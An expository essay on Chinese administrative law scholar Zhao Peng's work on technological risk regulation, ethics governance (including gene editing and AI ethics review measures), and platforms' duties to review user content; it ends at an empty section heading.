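# Zhao Peng on regulating technological risk and China's generative AI rules

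## Zhao Peng's career and theory of risk in administrative law

Zhao Peng (赵鹏) is a Chinese legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. He specializes in administrative law, which determines what government bodies may do, on what grounds and by what procedure. Within that field he studies risk regulation, which is government action to reduce a possible harm before it happens, often before scientists can tell how likely the harm is. Zhao first wrote about food safety and health, then about research ethics, and later about online platforms and digital technology. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures, raise many of the same legal questions.

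Zhao took all his law degrees at the same university, finishing with a doctorate in 2009. He was an associate professor there when he spent the academic year 2015–16 at the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's centre for health law. *Peng Zhao*, the centre's profile of him, outlines his career to that point. He sat on expert panels that advised the health authorities on amending the Food Safety Law, and he advised the Ministry of Science and Technology on its rules for laboratory animals. He went to Harvard to study American food and drug law, health law and bioethics. A workshop there run by the health lawyer I. Glenn Cohen gave him a new interest in how states regulate research on human subjects, and on his return he began a state-funded project on China's oversight of the life sciences.

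Zhao framed his theory of risk broadly from the start and drew his cases from food, so his move away from food is less abrupt than it looks. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Introducing New Blogger Peng Zhao* (2015) lists eleven of his articles from 2010 to 2015, and five have titles about risk regulation in general, with no product named. Two of those titles include "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society whose main dangers come from its own industry and technology.

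### The strain on ordinary legal rules

Tort law deals with danger after an injury, by making whoever caused it pay. The state can also act beforehand by restricting who enters a trade, setting standards, or forcing firms to disclose what they know. Fu Weigang (傅蔚冈) argues in *对公共风险的政府规制*, an essay on the regulation of public risks, that tort law alone is no longer enough. The activities that create these risks are morally neutral and mostly useful, but they do great damage when they go wrong. Large-scale regulation dates from the 1960s and aims to lower the total risk, whereas tort law aims at justice in the individual case.

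Early action fits badly with the usual model of a lawful decision, in which the legislature sets a condition, an official proves that it is met, and the statute fixes what may follow. An inspector who fines a shop for selling milk past its date can cite the statute and produce the carton as proof. An official who wants to restrict a new additive that has not yet hurt anyone has a less definite statute to apply and weaker evidence.

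The legislative mandate is the first thing to weaken, because no legislature can list every additive and every dose in advance. It therefore writes in broad terms and leaves the rest to the agency. Zhang Chujia (章楚加) (2021), in *环境风险规制中的民意困局及其破解*, finds that this vaguer authorisation has weakened the law's control over environmental regulators. Jin Zining (金自宁) (2014), in *风险规制时代的授权与裁量*, reaches a similar diagnosis through an American case in which the trucking industry challenged federal air-quality standards. American courts can check an agency by asking whether the legislature's instruction was intelligible or whether the agency used its discretion reasonably. Jin thinks either check can substitute for the other, but that both depend on judges having a realistic idea of how risk regulation works.

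Song Hualin (宋华琳) (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, repeats a standard definition of risk as the total damage multiplied by the probability of that damage within a given period. For a new technology, both numbers may be missing. Wang Guisong (王贵松) (2026) explains why in *作为治理工具的风险评估*, a study of risk assessment as a tool of governance. The harm may not have occurred yet, or may spread across the globe and over decades, so nobody can measure its size. Nobody can calculate its probability either, because that requires counting many similar events and none have happened yet.

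Officials therefore ask specialists for a risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious a harm is before anyone decides what to do about it. Because the evidence is incomplete, the specialists must choose which studies to trust, which group of people to study and how large a safety margin to leave, and they often disagree. Each choice favours some people over others, so a decision that looks scientific can include a value judgement by specialists whom no legislature chose to make it.

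Zhao's titles show how he approaches this problem. "Knowledge and Legitimacy", from 2011, pairs the expertise needed to decide with the authority to do so, which have become separate. One of two articles on risk from 2014 concerns the influence of policy and preference on risk assessment "and Its Legal Regulation", wording that commits him to the claims that preferences enter the expert step and that their influence is a matter for law. The other treats the prevention of technological risk as a government responsibility and looks for decision rules to go with it, using genetically modified crops as the case. Together, the papers take the fairly demanding position that the state must act under uncertainty and that the law must cover the scientific assessments behind its actions.

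Zhao's work on enforcement is similarly concerned with the limits of a remedy, in this case punitive damages. The abstract of his *惩罚性赔偿的行政法反思* describes them as China's response to the failure of administrative regulation. They give private people a reason to help police the market, but they have also led to excessive and inefficient lawsuits, in which claimants exploit unreasonable, inconsistent or unclear rules. Zhao wants courts to get better at controlling private enforcers and lawmakers to fit damages to existing regulation, but he does not call for abolishing punitive damages.

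### Iodised salt as a test

Zhao's article on preference uses the risk assessment of iodised salt as its case. It is a good case because the body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, but both too little and too much raise the risk of thyroid disease, as the Chinese Nutrition Society (中国营养学会) explains in a review of the research.

The argument for adding iodine to salt is strong. Surveys in the 1970s found iodine deficiency disease in every province-level region except Shanghai, according to the Chinese Medical Association and Chinese Nutrition Society's *中国居民补碘指南* (2018), a national guideline on iodine intake. Nearly 35 million people had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid, and 250,000 had cretinism, which stunts physical and mental development. Iodised salt in the affected areas reduced these numbers, but 7.76 million cases of goitre and 188,000 of typical cretinism remained when the government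 made iodisation universal in the 1990s.

Science can establish how much iodine is too much for an adult. Chinese researchers ran a double-blind randomised trial and put the safe upper limit at 600 micrograms a day. Children, pregnant women and nursing mothers are more sensitive, and researchers can hardly run such trials on them. According to the Nutrition Society, early work on standards for children relied on two experiments with 19 toddlers in all, 12 of them malnourished. Chinese teams have since compared regions whose water naturally contains different amounts of iodine. Somebody still has to decide how far to extrapolate from this kind of evidence and how much safety margin to add, because the data don't settle either question.

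The choice of population matters just as much. In 2018 the Xinyang Evening News (信阳晚报) reported in *今天你家吃的是加碘盐吗?* that the latest monitoring showed adequate iodine nutrition across the country, with no province over the limit. It also reported that monitoring in 2014 had found pregnant women short of iodine in 19 provinces. Two assessors can therefore reach different conclusions without misreading the figures if one looks at the whole population and the other at pregnant women.

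Beyond that point the question is one of policy. Multiplying damage by probability gives one number for iodine deficiency and another for excess, but it doesn't establish how to weigh a child's lost intelligence against an adult's overactive thyroid, or whether people should be free to opt out. China's policy has changed over time. Shoppers once needed a doctor's prescription for salt without iodine. In 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the salt industry to maintain coverage of iodized salt while also meeting demand for non-iodized salt, and by 2018 large supermarkets stocked it. In February 2026, 14 government departments issued a plan for "targeted" prevention that runs to 2030, as Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) (2026) reported. Living standards and the weight officials gave to consumers' wishes changed over those years, while thyroid physiology did not.

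If the law is to govern these preferences, as Zhao's title proposes, there must at least be a record of which group the assessors put first, what margin they added, and which of the two harms they treated as worse.

### Whose values, and at what stage

Qi Jiangang (戚建刚) (2009), in *风险认知模式及其行政法制之意蕴*, starts from the public instead of the assessor. Qi draws on the American psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked experts and laypeople to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Laypeople ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Laypeople ranked X-rays twenty-fourth, while experts ranked them seventh. Part of the gap is error, since people overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and part is a difference in values. On Qi's account, experts multiply deaths by likelihood, whereas the public also cares whether a risk is voluntary, whether it falls on the weak and whether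 it affects the next generation.

A government can therefore go wrong in either direction. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the city of Baoji ordered the dismissal of the responsible county and township leaders if a single case appeared in their area, a policy Qi attributes to panic. In the United States, energy officials treated opposition to a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain as ignorance, and they lost years of time and most of the public's trust. Qi's reforms include wider duties to disclose risk information and better communication between experts and the public. In the most interesting reform, agencies would start from experts' numerical estimates and then adjust for the qualities of a risk that the public cares about. Qi's example is melamine, the industrial chemical that made more than 290,000 infants ill in 2008 through contaminated milk powder. American regulators had found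 traces below 2.5 parts per million harmless, but China banned any deliberate addition to food, particularly to protect infants.

Qi's other use of the milk scandal is less convincing. Until 2008 China exempted some food producers from routine quality inspections, and the State Council scrapped the exemption within days of the scandal. Qi suggests that the scheme may have been a scapegoat and that public fear prevailed over expert judgment. But the evidence that the scheme worked was a government survey of 2,152 exempt firms that reported rising output, sales, profits and exports, and savings on inspection fees, none of which measures safety. The public seems to have overturned something closer to an industrial policy than to an expert estimate of risk. Zhao's work on preference helps to identify this kind of mixture of policy and expertise.

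Qi and Zhao differ over where in the process the law should intervene. Qi leaves the experts' calculation largely intact and corrects the result afterwards. Zhao is concerned about preferences inside the calculation, which a later correction may never reach. The remedies are compatible, though, and Qi's later article *我国食品安全风险规制模式之转型* (2011) brings the public in much earlier. In it, Qi criticises China's top-down system of food regulation and proposes a cooperative one, in which officials, experts, interested parties and the general public all have roles from setting the agenda onwards.

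Su Yu's (苏宇) *风险预防原则的结构化阐释* addresses the decision that follows the assessment. It examines the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty does not by itself bar the state from acting against a serious possible harm. Stated this way, the rule allows the state to do a great deal but gives it very little direction. Gao Jianxun's (高建勋) *论转基因产业化的风险预防原则* (2017) compares how the European Union and the United States regulate genetically modified crops, the case that Zhao used for his decision rules. The European Union applies a strong version of the principle and imposes strict precautions, while the United States treats the modified product like its conventional equivalent, which Gao considers a weak form of precaution.

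Su tries to structure the principle by identifying four elements in any version of it: an expected harm, uncertainty about that harm, a preventive measure and a means of proof. Four narrower rules follow. The law should positively authorise action under uncertainty. Measures should be proportionate overall. Officials should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call the minimax rule. The burden of proof should be reversed, so that it can fall on those who say an activity is safe. Su also wants agencies to revise their measures as knowledge grows.

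Nothing here contradicts Zhao, and Su's first rule directly answers the problem of the weak mandate. But the salt case suggests that the rules may conflict. Minimax supports keeping iodine in ordinary salt, because cretinism is worse than an overactive thyroid. Reversing the burden of proof could lead to the opposite result, since the state added the iodine and would have to show that it is safe for everyone. Someone still has to rank the rules, which is another policy choice.

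The clearest disagreement is with Wang, who does not cite Zhao. Wang accepts that state-run risk assessment is never purely technical and concludes that it must meet the general demands of administrative law, but distinguishes between types of assessment. In Wang's view, an environmental assessment of a planned road or factory concerns a particular site, so the neighbours have a right to be heard and the wider public should be consulted. A food safety assessment usually concerns a substance in general. Wang considers it more objective, sees less need for public participation, and would have agencies defer heavily to the technical body, though interested parties should have a hearing when the assessment targets a specific product. Wang also quotes the administrative lawyer Shen Kui, who considers the assessment itself basically scientific, but not the decisions on whether, when and in what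 order to assess.

Iodised salt does not fit that division well. The assessment concerns food and names no site, yet pregnant women and people with thyroid disease have conflicting interests in it. If preferences can shape the result, as Zhao claims in the title, it is hard to justify low participation on the ground that the work is technical. Wang's argument is stronger on what courts can do. In one case Wang discusses, 204 Hangzhou residents challenged the approval of a road project. The court quashed the approval because the environmental bureau had approved the report on the day it arrived, without the public notice and survey that provincial rules required. When residents near the Beijing–Shenyang railway disputed the noise and vibration findings, the court checked whether the assessors had followed the technical standards but did not review their expert judgement. Judges can readily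 spot a same-day approval, but they are much less likely to notice which population an assessor chose to study unless a rule required the assessor to record it.

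## Ethics in the governance of technology

The dispute over iodised salt is about physical harm, even though values affect how assessors measure it. Other technologies would raise objections even if they injured nobody. If a perfectly safe procedure let parents choose a child's height, many people would still ask whether parents should use it.

Zhao takes up this kind of objection in *科技治理“伦理化”的法律意涵* (2022), an article on the legal meaning of "ethicisation" (伦理化). He uses the word for a shift in how states govern technology. States used to concentrate on risks to health and the environment, but now also respond to effects on human agency, the rules of social life and values.

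Zhao thinks this shift undermines the legal habit of separating a technology from its use, which lets the law leave the technology to engineers and regulate only the use. In *科技治理的伦理之维及其法治化路径*, Zhao and his university colleague Xie Yaowen (谢尧雯) argue more bluntly that the law should stop treating technology as a neutral tool and recognise that it carries values (2022). If technology carries values, whoever decides its design also makes choices for the people who will live with it, and those people have some claim to be heard. Zhao therefore wants decisions about technology to become "moderately" (适度) more democratic and open to society.

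Zhao sees three difficulties. The relationship between a technology and society is uncertain, so members of the public consulted early on cannot know what they are agreeing to. Widening the terms of a decision is also hard, because a procedure designed to test safety and performance has no obvious place for an objection about dignity. Finally, ethical positions differ and change, so a consensus reached this year may not last.

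Zhao warns against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society can only adjust to it. He wants the law to protect people's capacity to adapt, which means keeping choices open while they learn how a technology affects them.

As a remedy, Zhao proposes that "upstream", in research and design, the law should set principles and procedures that build ethical questions into the work, so that researchers consider more than usefulness. "Downstream", where people use the technology, regulation should respond to what they actually do with it. He hopes for a continuing dialogue about how a technology's practical value relates to the values of the society around it.

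Zhao's article with Xie is more specific about the participants in this dialogue and its rules. It proposes a standing system of ethical deliberation that would produce guidance with some binding force. It also proposes rules of conduct at several levels and regulated self-regulation, in which private or professional bodies set and apply rules under duties and supervision imposed by the state.

Both articles came out a few months after the Communist Party and the State Council made ethics a general policy for science. In a joint opinion on strengthening the ethical governance of technology, *关于加强科技伦理治理的意见* (2022), the two bodies called for ethics to come first and to apply throughout research and development. They also conceded that China's institutions for this were incomplete and uneven across fields. The opinion left open how far the law should intervene, which is the question Zhao and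 Xie address.

### Gene editing, upstream and downstream

Zhao states the scheme in general terms, so applying it to a case takes some inference. A hard case comes from the life sciences, whose oversight he began to study after his year at Harvard. In November 2018 the press reported that He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had produced the first babies with edited genes. Zheng Ge (郑戈) (2019), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examines the affair in *迈向生命宪制*. The babies' father carried HIV. He Jiankui targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter immune cells, in the hope of making the children resistant.

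That afternoon 122 scientists condemned the work. Investigators in Guangdong province later found that He had deliberately evaded supervision and used a technique of uncertain safety and effectiveness for a purpose the state prohibited. Ministry guidelines on embryonic stem cells already barred researchers from implanting genetically modified embryos, but set no penalty for doing so. The hospital had failed to register its ethics committee with the health authorities. Zheng regards that failure as incidental and doubts that registration would have stopped the experiment.

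Upstream duties of the kind Zhao proposes would have applied before anyone edited an embryo. The most familiar is ethics review, in which a committee can approve a research project, require changes or refuse it on ethical grounds. Uncertain safety would have been reason enough to refuse He's project, but a committee that looked only at safety would have missed a problem Zheng identifies. The parents could sign a consent form, but the person who would live with the edited genes did not yet exist and so could not consent, however accurate the editing was.

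Downstream, gene editing has uses that call for different rules. Editing the ordinary body cells of a sick adult affects only that adult, while an edit to an embryo passes to later generations. A doctor might use either to treat an inherited disease, to protect against infection or, one day, to make someone stronger or cleverer. A single rule would be too strict for some of these uses and too lax for others. If regulators set rules by use, they can permit treatment, forbid enhancement and revise their decisions about the uses in between.

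Embryo editing also exposes a weakness in the downstream half. Responsive regulation depends on observing a use and correcting it, but nobody can remove a heritable change from the descendants who carry it. For such uses, the law has to set limits in advance, and most of the protection must come from upstream.

### Zheng Ge's separation of risk from ethics

Zheng would divide the work differently, arguing that current regulation confuses questions of fact with questions of value and gives both to the same experts. Specialist regulators would handle factual questions, such as whether a gene-editing tool cuts DNA in the wrong place. Scientists are good at finding means to a given end, but their training gives them no special authority to choose it. Zheng would therefore leave questions of value, such as whether parents may improve their children's genes, to public debate and the legislature.

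The case for this division rests largely on what happens without it. In 1975 more than 140 experts, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should continue under safeguards. Forty years later two of the organisers convened a similar meeting on gene editing in Napa, which reached a similar result. Zheng sees these meetings as a profession writing its own rules in its own interest. He sees the same self-interest in a 2018 report by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which found heritable editing ethically acceptable if it served the future person's welfare and did not deepen social divisions. Zheng argues that hospital ethics committees do not solve the problem, because bioethicists who work with doctors for years come to share their outlook.

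The history is less one-sided than this suggests, because the Napa group also called for a halt to any clinical use of embryo editing, which a purely self-interested profession would be unlikely to do. Zheng's examples of the alternative are stronger. Germany's parliament passed an Embryo Protection Act in 1990 that made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to alter human reproductive genes in order to produce a child, while leaving laboratory work alone. France has had a permanent national ethics committee since 1983. It is independent of the hospitals, and only 16 of its 40 members come from life-science and medical research institutions.

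Zhao's texts give a reason to question the division itself. If technology carries values, as he and Xie maintain, the technical file already contains some of the ethical dispute. His earlier work on preferences in risk assessment supports this, since a regulator who accepts a given rate of editing errors has decided how much danger is tolerable, and for whom. Zheng's own categories face this problem. One covers editing with a plainly legitimate purpose, such as prevention, and controllable risks. The other covers editing with a disputed purpose and risks that are uncontrollable or may take generations to appear. He Jiankui's project had a preventive purpose and uncontrolled risks, so it falls partly into each. Zheng concedes that the model risks oversimplifying.

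Zheng is more persuasive, though, on who should decide. Deliberation can go on indefinitely, and a researcher with an embryo in the laboratory needs to know whether the work is allowed. Zhao's scheme allows a statutory ban at the top of its layered rules, but it doesn't identify the disputes that only a legislature should settle.

China has since adopted part of Zheng's division. The State Council's *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025), a regulation on new biomedical technologies in force since 1 May 2026, requires separate approvals from an academic committee and an ethics committee before clinical research begins. The regulation covers work on embryos that researchers then implant. The lead researcher must be a licensed physician with a senior title, and the hospital must be top-grade. The hospital must keep records for 30 years, or permanently if the research involves offspring. No one may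 conduct research that the state expressly prohibits or that raises "significant ethical issues".

These conditions would have excluded He, who was not a physician. But both committees belong to the hospital that wants to do the research. Zheng had welcomed a 2019 draft regulation that would have replaced hospital ethics committees with committees under the health authorities, but the final text does not. Instead, the hospital reports approved projects to the national health department within five working days, and the department has professional institutions evaluate them. The department must stop any project found to carry major technical or ethical risks. This is close to the regulated self-regulation that Zhao and Xie describe, although there is no evidence that the drafters took the idea from them. The system's success depends heavily on how carefully the department evaluates the projects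 that hospitals report.

The regulation only partly addresses one of Zheng's complaints. The 2019 draft listed improving bodily functions and extending life alongside treating disease, as though these purposes raised the same issues. The final definition omits the first two and refers to assessing health, preventing or treating disease, and "promoting health". "Promoting health" could still cover some enhancement, and a hospital committee will probably be the first to decide whether it does.

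### Ethics review of AI

In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, Zhao Jingwu (赵精武) (2025) of Beihang University finds that ethics review in China is often a formality. Zhao Jingwu attributes this to confusion about the purpose of reviewing AI projects, which leaves the scope, standards and procedure of review vague. Because the review applies social norms that are not legally compulsory, Zhao Jingwu treats it as a judgement on whether an innovation is reasonable, and argues that its role should therefore be limited. Its findings would inform decisions on regulation alongside the results of a security assessment.

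Zhao Jingwu would make a review committee compulsory only in sensitive fields of research. Review itself would apply to new ways of using AI, to projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and to the work of technology companies that act as gatekeepers. Limiting the committee requirement is attractive because, if every developer had to have a committee, many would appoint one that met rarely and approved everything. Its approval might then reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions. At He's hospital, the mere existence of a committee gave little protection.

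Zhao Peng's articles offer two replies. The first of his three difficulties is that nobody can reliably foresee a technology's effects on society, and a list of sensitive fields requires some of that foresight. He also asks for ethical inquiry during the research itself, which a committee cannot provide if it sees a finished proposal only once. Neither reply shows that compulsory committees work. Regulated self-regulation needs a supervisor who can tell whether a committee has reviewed a proposal or merely signed it, and this supervision is harder to set up than a committee.

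Procedures designed for medicine may also be unsuited to AI. Li Xueyao (李学尧) (2024), in *人工智能伦理的法律性质*, compares the two fields and finds that developers can build moral rules into AI systems themselves, that these rules depend more on context than in medicine, and that they must follow the technical process step by step. The first and third findings favour Zhao Peng's upstream duties, while the second favours his downstream ones, because a committee reviewing a model in development may not know where people will use it.

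In September 2023, ten bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued China's general rules on ethics review in science and technology, the trial measures *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*. These supplement measures from February 2023 on life science and medical research involving people, which also cover research on biological samples and health records. AI now has its own trial measures, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, which took effect on 20 March 2026. Ten departments issued them jointly, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

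The AI measures apply to research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an English translation, interprets them as requiring every university, research institute and company that develops AI to set up an ethics committee. The measures themselves are slightly less strict. They refer to the 2023 measures for the details of that duty, and they let an organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, send its projects to an outside service centre. This partly addresses Zhao Jingwu's concern, because a small firm can get a review without setting up its own committee.

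The procedure also varies with the risk:

| Type of project | Who reviews it | Usual maximum gap between follow-up reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Risks no greater than those of daily life | Two or more committee members | Set by the committee or centre |
| Ordinary projects | A meeting of at least five members | 12 months |
| Projects on the national high-risk list | The committee or centre, then outside experts | 6 months |

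The three entries on the high-risk list are human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake. The first two show ethicisation in law, because such systems can make someone emotionally dependent, or change what a whole society believes, without physically injuring anyone.

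The measures also raise the question of whose ethics the reviewers apply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introducing its translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says one purpose of the review is to confirm that AI does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A reviewer with that task is protecting one set of values, whereas Zhao Peng starts from the fact that ethical positions differ. The public has almost no part in the process. Committees must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, but the measures mention public participation only once, in an article about publicity and education, which falls short of even "moderate" democratisation.

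Zheng would object instead that the AI measures combine technical and ethical review, which the biomedical regulation keeps separate. The same committee considers whether a project serves human welfare, whether its benefits justify its risks, whether the training data are fair and whether the model holds up under extreme conditions. Combining the reviews makes sense on Zhao Peng's view of technology, because the choice of training data is both a technical and an ethical decision. But it is a lot of work for five people to complete in 30 days.

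It is still unclear whether they will do it seriously. The measures require the organisation to protect its committee's independence, but the organisation also supplies the committee's staff, offices and budget. Committees must register on a national platform and report every year. The measures create no penalties of their own and leave violations to be handled under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), so the practical details are still being worked out.

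A project on the high-risk list can skip review by outside experts if it already falls under a registration, filing or approval scheme that includes ethical requirements. This exception matters particularly for generative AI, because the measures list the rules on generative AI services as an example of such a scheme. The developer's own committee or a service centre still reviews the project, but the only outside check on its ethics may then come from the officials who handle the filing.

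## Platforms as checkers of their users

Besides examining their own projects through ethics committees, companies must examine what other people do under Chinese law. Platform responsibility means an online platform's legal duties for what its users post, sell or do. When public law requires a platform to check its users' content or conduct, that checking is called private review. Zhao's 2016 article *私人审查的界限* examines how far trading platforms should answer to regulators for their users' content.

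Officials turned to platforms to check users because they lacked the technology and staff to do it themselves. Kong Xiangwen (孔祥稳) (2020) explains in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* that platforms are well placed to do this because every public post passes through their servers, where a keyword filter can stop it before anyone reads it. Platforms also hold the registration details that identify the author, and they can track a post as it spreads, stop it from spreading further and close the account.

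Platforms' duties have grown over time. State Council rules from 2000 listed eight kinds of forbidden content and a catch-all, and required services to stop transmitting, record and report anything "obviously" on the list. A 2012 decision by the national legislature and the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, added a duty to remove such content and stop it spreading, and left out "obviously". When Kong wrote, a platform that seriously failed in these duties could be fined up to 500,000 yuan or lose its website or licence, and the managers responsible also faced fines. The University of Cologne's *Making the Private Public* (2023) describes the resulting duty to monitor as almost comprehensive. Platforms must back up their filters with trained human reviewers and look for content forbidden by laws, regulations and even "relevant state provisions".

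### What private review gains and costs

Kong credits Zhao and other administrative lawyers with recognising that private review makes regulation more efficient but often escapes three controls that bind officials: a measure must be proportionate, it must have a basis in law, and the person affected must get a fair procedure. An agency that punishes someone has to give its reasons and hear a reply, whereas a platform can delete a post without doing either. Kong, citing Zhao, considers this freedom an important reason why platforms govern so efficiently. Any procedure the law adds will therefore reduce some of the efficiency that made platforms attractive to regulators.

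Kong also draws on Zhao's argument against requiring people to check all content. This would raise costs and slow the flow of information, and it could lead large platforms with varied content to innovate less. Zhao supports the argument with a comparison to Europe and the United States, where platforms usually owe less care over content that breaks administrative rules than over content that infringes a private right. Kong's explanation is that copyright owners provide evidence when they complain, but nobody provides comparable proof that a rumour threatens "social stability".

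Kong adds that the harm stems from vague drafting. The Cybersecurity Law requires a platform to act when it "discovers" illegal content, which could mean receiving an official order, receiving a complaint or searching constantly. Yin Peipei (尹培培) (2018), in *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则*, reads the word to mean that agencies may punish a platform only if it was at fault. Yin finds that in practice agencies ignore fault and punish arbitrarily, partly because they are used to enforcing the law through special campaigns.

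A platform in this position has good reason to delete too much. It loses very little by removing a lawful post, but may lose its licence if it leaves up an unlawful one. Kong shows the effect in the terms for WeChat's public accounts, which list 12 kinds of forbidden content. The first eight match the State Council's list, but the next three go further, and one of them turns broad principles such as "national interest" and "public order" into grounds for removal. Complaints add to the pressure, because users face no penalty for false reports. In one case a platform deleted a typhoon warning from the national weather service that was labelled "yellow", which is also Chinese slang for pornography.

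Kong would restore the "obviously illegal" test, so that platforms act on their own judgement only where any reasonable person would see the breach. A platform that ran a suitable screening system would have met its duty even if it missed some illegal content. Where content harms only private interests, platforms would wait for an official order or a notice from the person harmed. These changes would remove much of the incentive to over-delete, but they wouldn't stop a filter from misreading "yellow". Kong would also send doubtful cases to officials. Platforms were given the checking role because officials had limited capacity, so the proposal works only if doubtful cases are fairly rare.

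Kong and Zhao agree about most of this. The main difference is that Kong bases users' protection on the constitution and asks the legislature to write into internet law duties to respect basic rights, including free expression. In later articles, Zhao argues more from what a platform does and what it has a reason to do.

### Rides, rooms and meals

In *平台、信息和个体* (2018), Zhao considers platforms through which individuals sell rides, rooms and meals to one another. He leaves out shared bicycles and umbrellas because a company that buys them centrally and rents them out by the hour poses no new legal problem. The rest of this "sharing economy" has three features that existing law did not anticipate. A platform organises the trade, it keeps order mainly through information, and individuals trade directly with strangers on a large scale.

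Regulation usually assumes a company that employs staff and answers for what they do. A ride-hailing platform may employ no drivers, yet it assigns trips and sets fares. Supporters say such platforms succeed because they make it easier for buyers and sellers to find each other. Critics attribute their success to regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that costly rules don't apply to it. Zhao finds some truth in both views. Before room-letting sites existed, finding a suitable private room took so much effort that travellers mostly used hotel chains, so avoiding the rules can't be the whole explanation.

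Officials cannot know in advance which form of business will turn out better. Zhao therefore proposes organisational neutrality, under which the law places substantively equal duties on old and new businesses and favours neither. He applies this principle to age limits for ride-hailing cars. National rules set the limit at eight years, and many cities set stricter limits, some as low as one year. Zhao accepts that cities may differ over safety, but if a city lets its taxis run for much longer than its ride-hailing cars, the rule discriminates against the platform.

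In his harder example, a passenger is injured, and national rules make the platform liable as the carrier, as if it ran the cars itself. Zhao thinks this forces the platform to take the drivers in-house and so penalises a business built on independent drivers. Treating the platform as a mere information service would be no better, because drivers often cannot pay damages and their private insurance excludes commercial trips. The rule is meant to spare passengers unnecessary risks for which they can't get full compensation. Zhao would therefore let platforms provide compulsory insurance in place of carrier liability.

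Insurance compensates injured people, but it may do less to prevent injuries than making the platform pay for them itself. A platform that pays for every accident has a reason to vet its drivers, while one that pays a premium has that reason only if the insurer charges more for careless vetting. This matters because Zhao himself criticises Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, for failing to check drivers' backgrounds.

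He makes that criticism while arguing that information can replace some regulation. Governments license and inspect businesses largely because buyers cannot judge quality. Passengers can now learn a good deal about a driver from ratings, reviews and satellite tracking, and Zhao thinks these protect them about as well as the traditional taxi system does. He thinks China in particular can benefit, because excessive licensing and standards written mainly by officials survive there from the planned economy.

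The replacement works only where the platform has a motive to act and the information is good enough. Alibaba tests goods for fakes at its own expense because fakes drive buyers away. Platforms have less motive to run background checks, which cost money and can reduce the number of drivers. Short lets may disturb neighbours who are not the platform's customers. Zhao wants mandatory duties in cases like these. Food also needs traditional regulation, because diners often can't tell whether a meal was safe even after eating it.

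Information also gives platforms new ways to harm their users. A platform may infer misconduct from complaints and restrict an account under a user agreement that gives it wide discretion. It may arrange search results for its own profit, or use what it knows about customers against them. Zhao expected artificial intelligence to make this worse, because platforms would know more about their users and have a strong incentive to manipulate what they buy. He suggested that platforms should have a duty of loyalty, similar to a trustee's, over the information users give them.

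The last feature, direct dealing between individuals, makes it harder to separate business from private life. The law mostly leaves occasional private dealings alone, out of respect for personal freedom and because policing them isn't worth the expense. Zhao describes a case in Nanjing in which more than ten colleagues pooled their money and had one of them cook for the group in a rented flat. Officials called it an unlicensed food business and fined them 150,000 yuan, which Zhao considers excessive interference. But the reasons for leaving private dealings alone don't apply to thousands of sales to strangers, which have little to do with friendship and can change a whole neighbourhood.

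Zhao sorts these dealings by whether they use idle resources. Someone who buys a flat to let to tourists is running a business and should follow business rules, adjusted for small scale. Someone who occasionally lets a spare room should face separate, lighter rules, designed so that full-time operators cannot exploit them. Some Chinese cities, for instance, cap the price of shared car journeys and the number a driver may offer each day, to keep out disguised taxis. Zhao accepts that purpose but questions whether a city needs both caps.

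Zhao admits that "idle" is hard to define. A private car may stand unused all day, but driving passengers in it takes more fuel, road space and labour. He answers that every legal category has unclear edges and that regulators can draw the line. Caps on trips, or on nights let per year, are probably the workable version of his test, because an official can count trips or nights without asking what the owner would otherwise have done with the car or room.

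### Fairness and the safe harbour

By 2021 Zhao was a professor and headed his university's institute for law-based government. His essay *平台公正* ("Platform fairness", 2021) deals mainly with dominant platforms, which he thinks have made the internet centralised again. He wants the law to strengthen their obligations to take care over users' illegal acts and to provide a universal service.

Zhao also rejects neutrality as the basic principle for regulating platforms. This does not contradict the organisational neutrality in his earlier article, which means that lawmakers should not favour one form of business. The neutrality he rejects comes from traditional internet law, under which carriers must treat all traffic alike. A platform that actively matches buyers with sellers can't do that. Zhao would instead allow such a platform to treat users differently on fair grounds, and would require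 it to follow due process and respect public ethics. This position is firmer on procedure than his 2018 article, which asked only for baseline protection where users' basic interests were at stake.

A stronger duty of care risks weakening the safe harbour in China's private law, a problem Yao Zhiwei (姚志伟) identified in *公法阴影下的避风港* (2018). The safe harbour, borrowed from American copyright law, spares platforms from searching for users' infringements, provided they act once they receive notice. Public law requires the same platforms to search, and Yao finds that this duty undermines the private protection in three ways. It can turn directly into a private-law duty to search. A platform that fails in the public duty may look negligent when sued. Even a platform that performs the duty may suffer, because its reviewing raises the standard of care it owes.

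Yao would build a "firewall" between the two duties and protect platforms from liability for doing the required checks. In a note to the 2021 essay, Zhao says that concern about courts carrying regulatory duties over into private claims deserves serious attention. But Yao's remedies limit the effects of the public duty, while Zhao also asks how demanding that duty should be. If lawmakers adopted Zhao's stronger duty of care without Yao's firewall, they could weaken the safe harbour further.

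### Punishment and hidden restrictions

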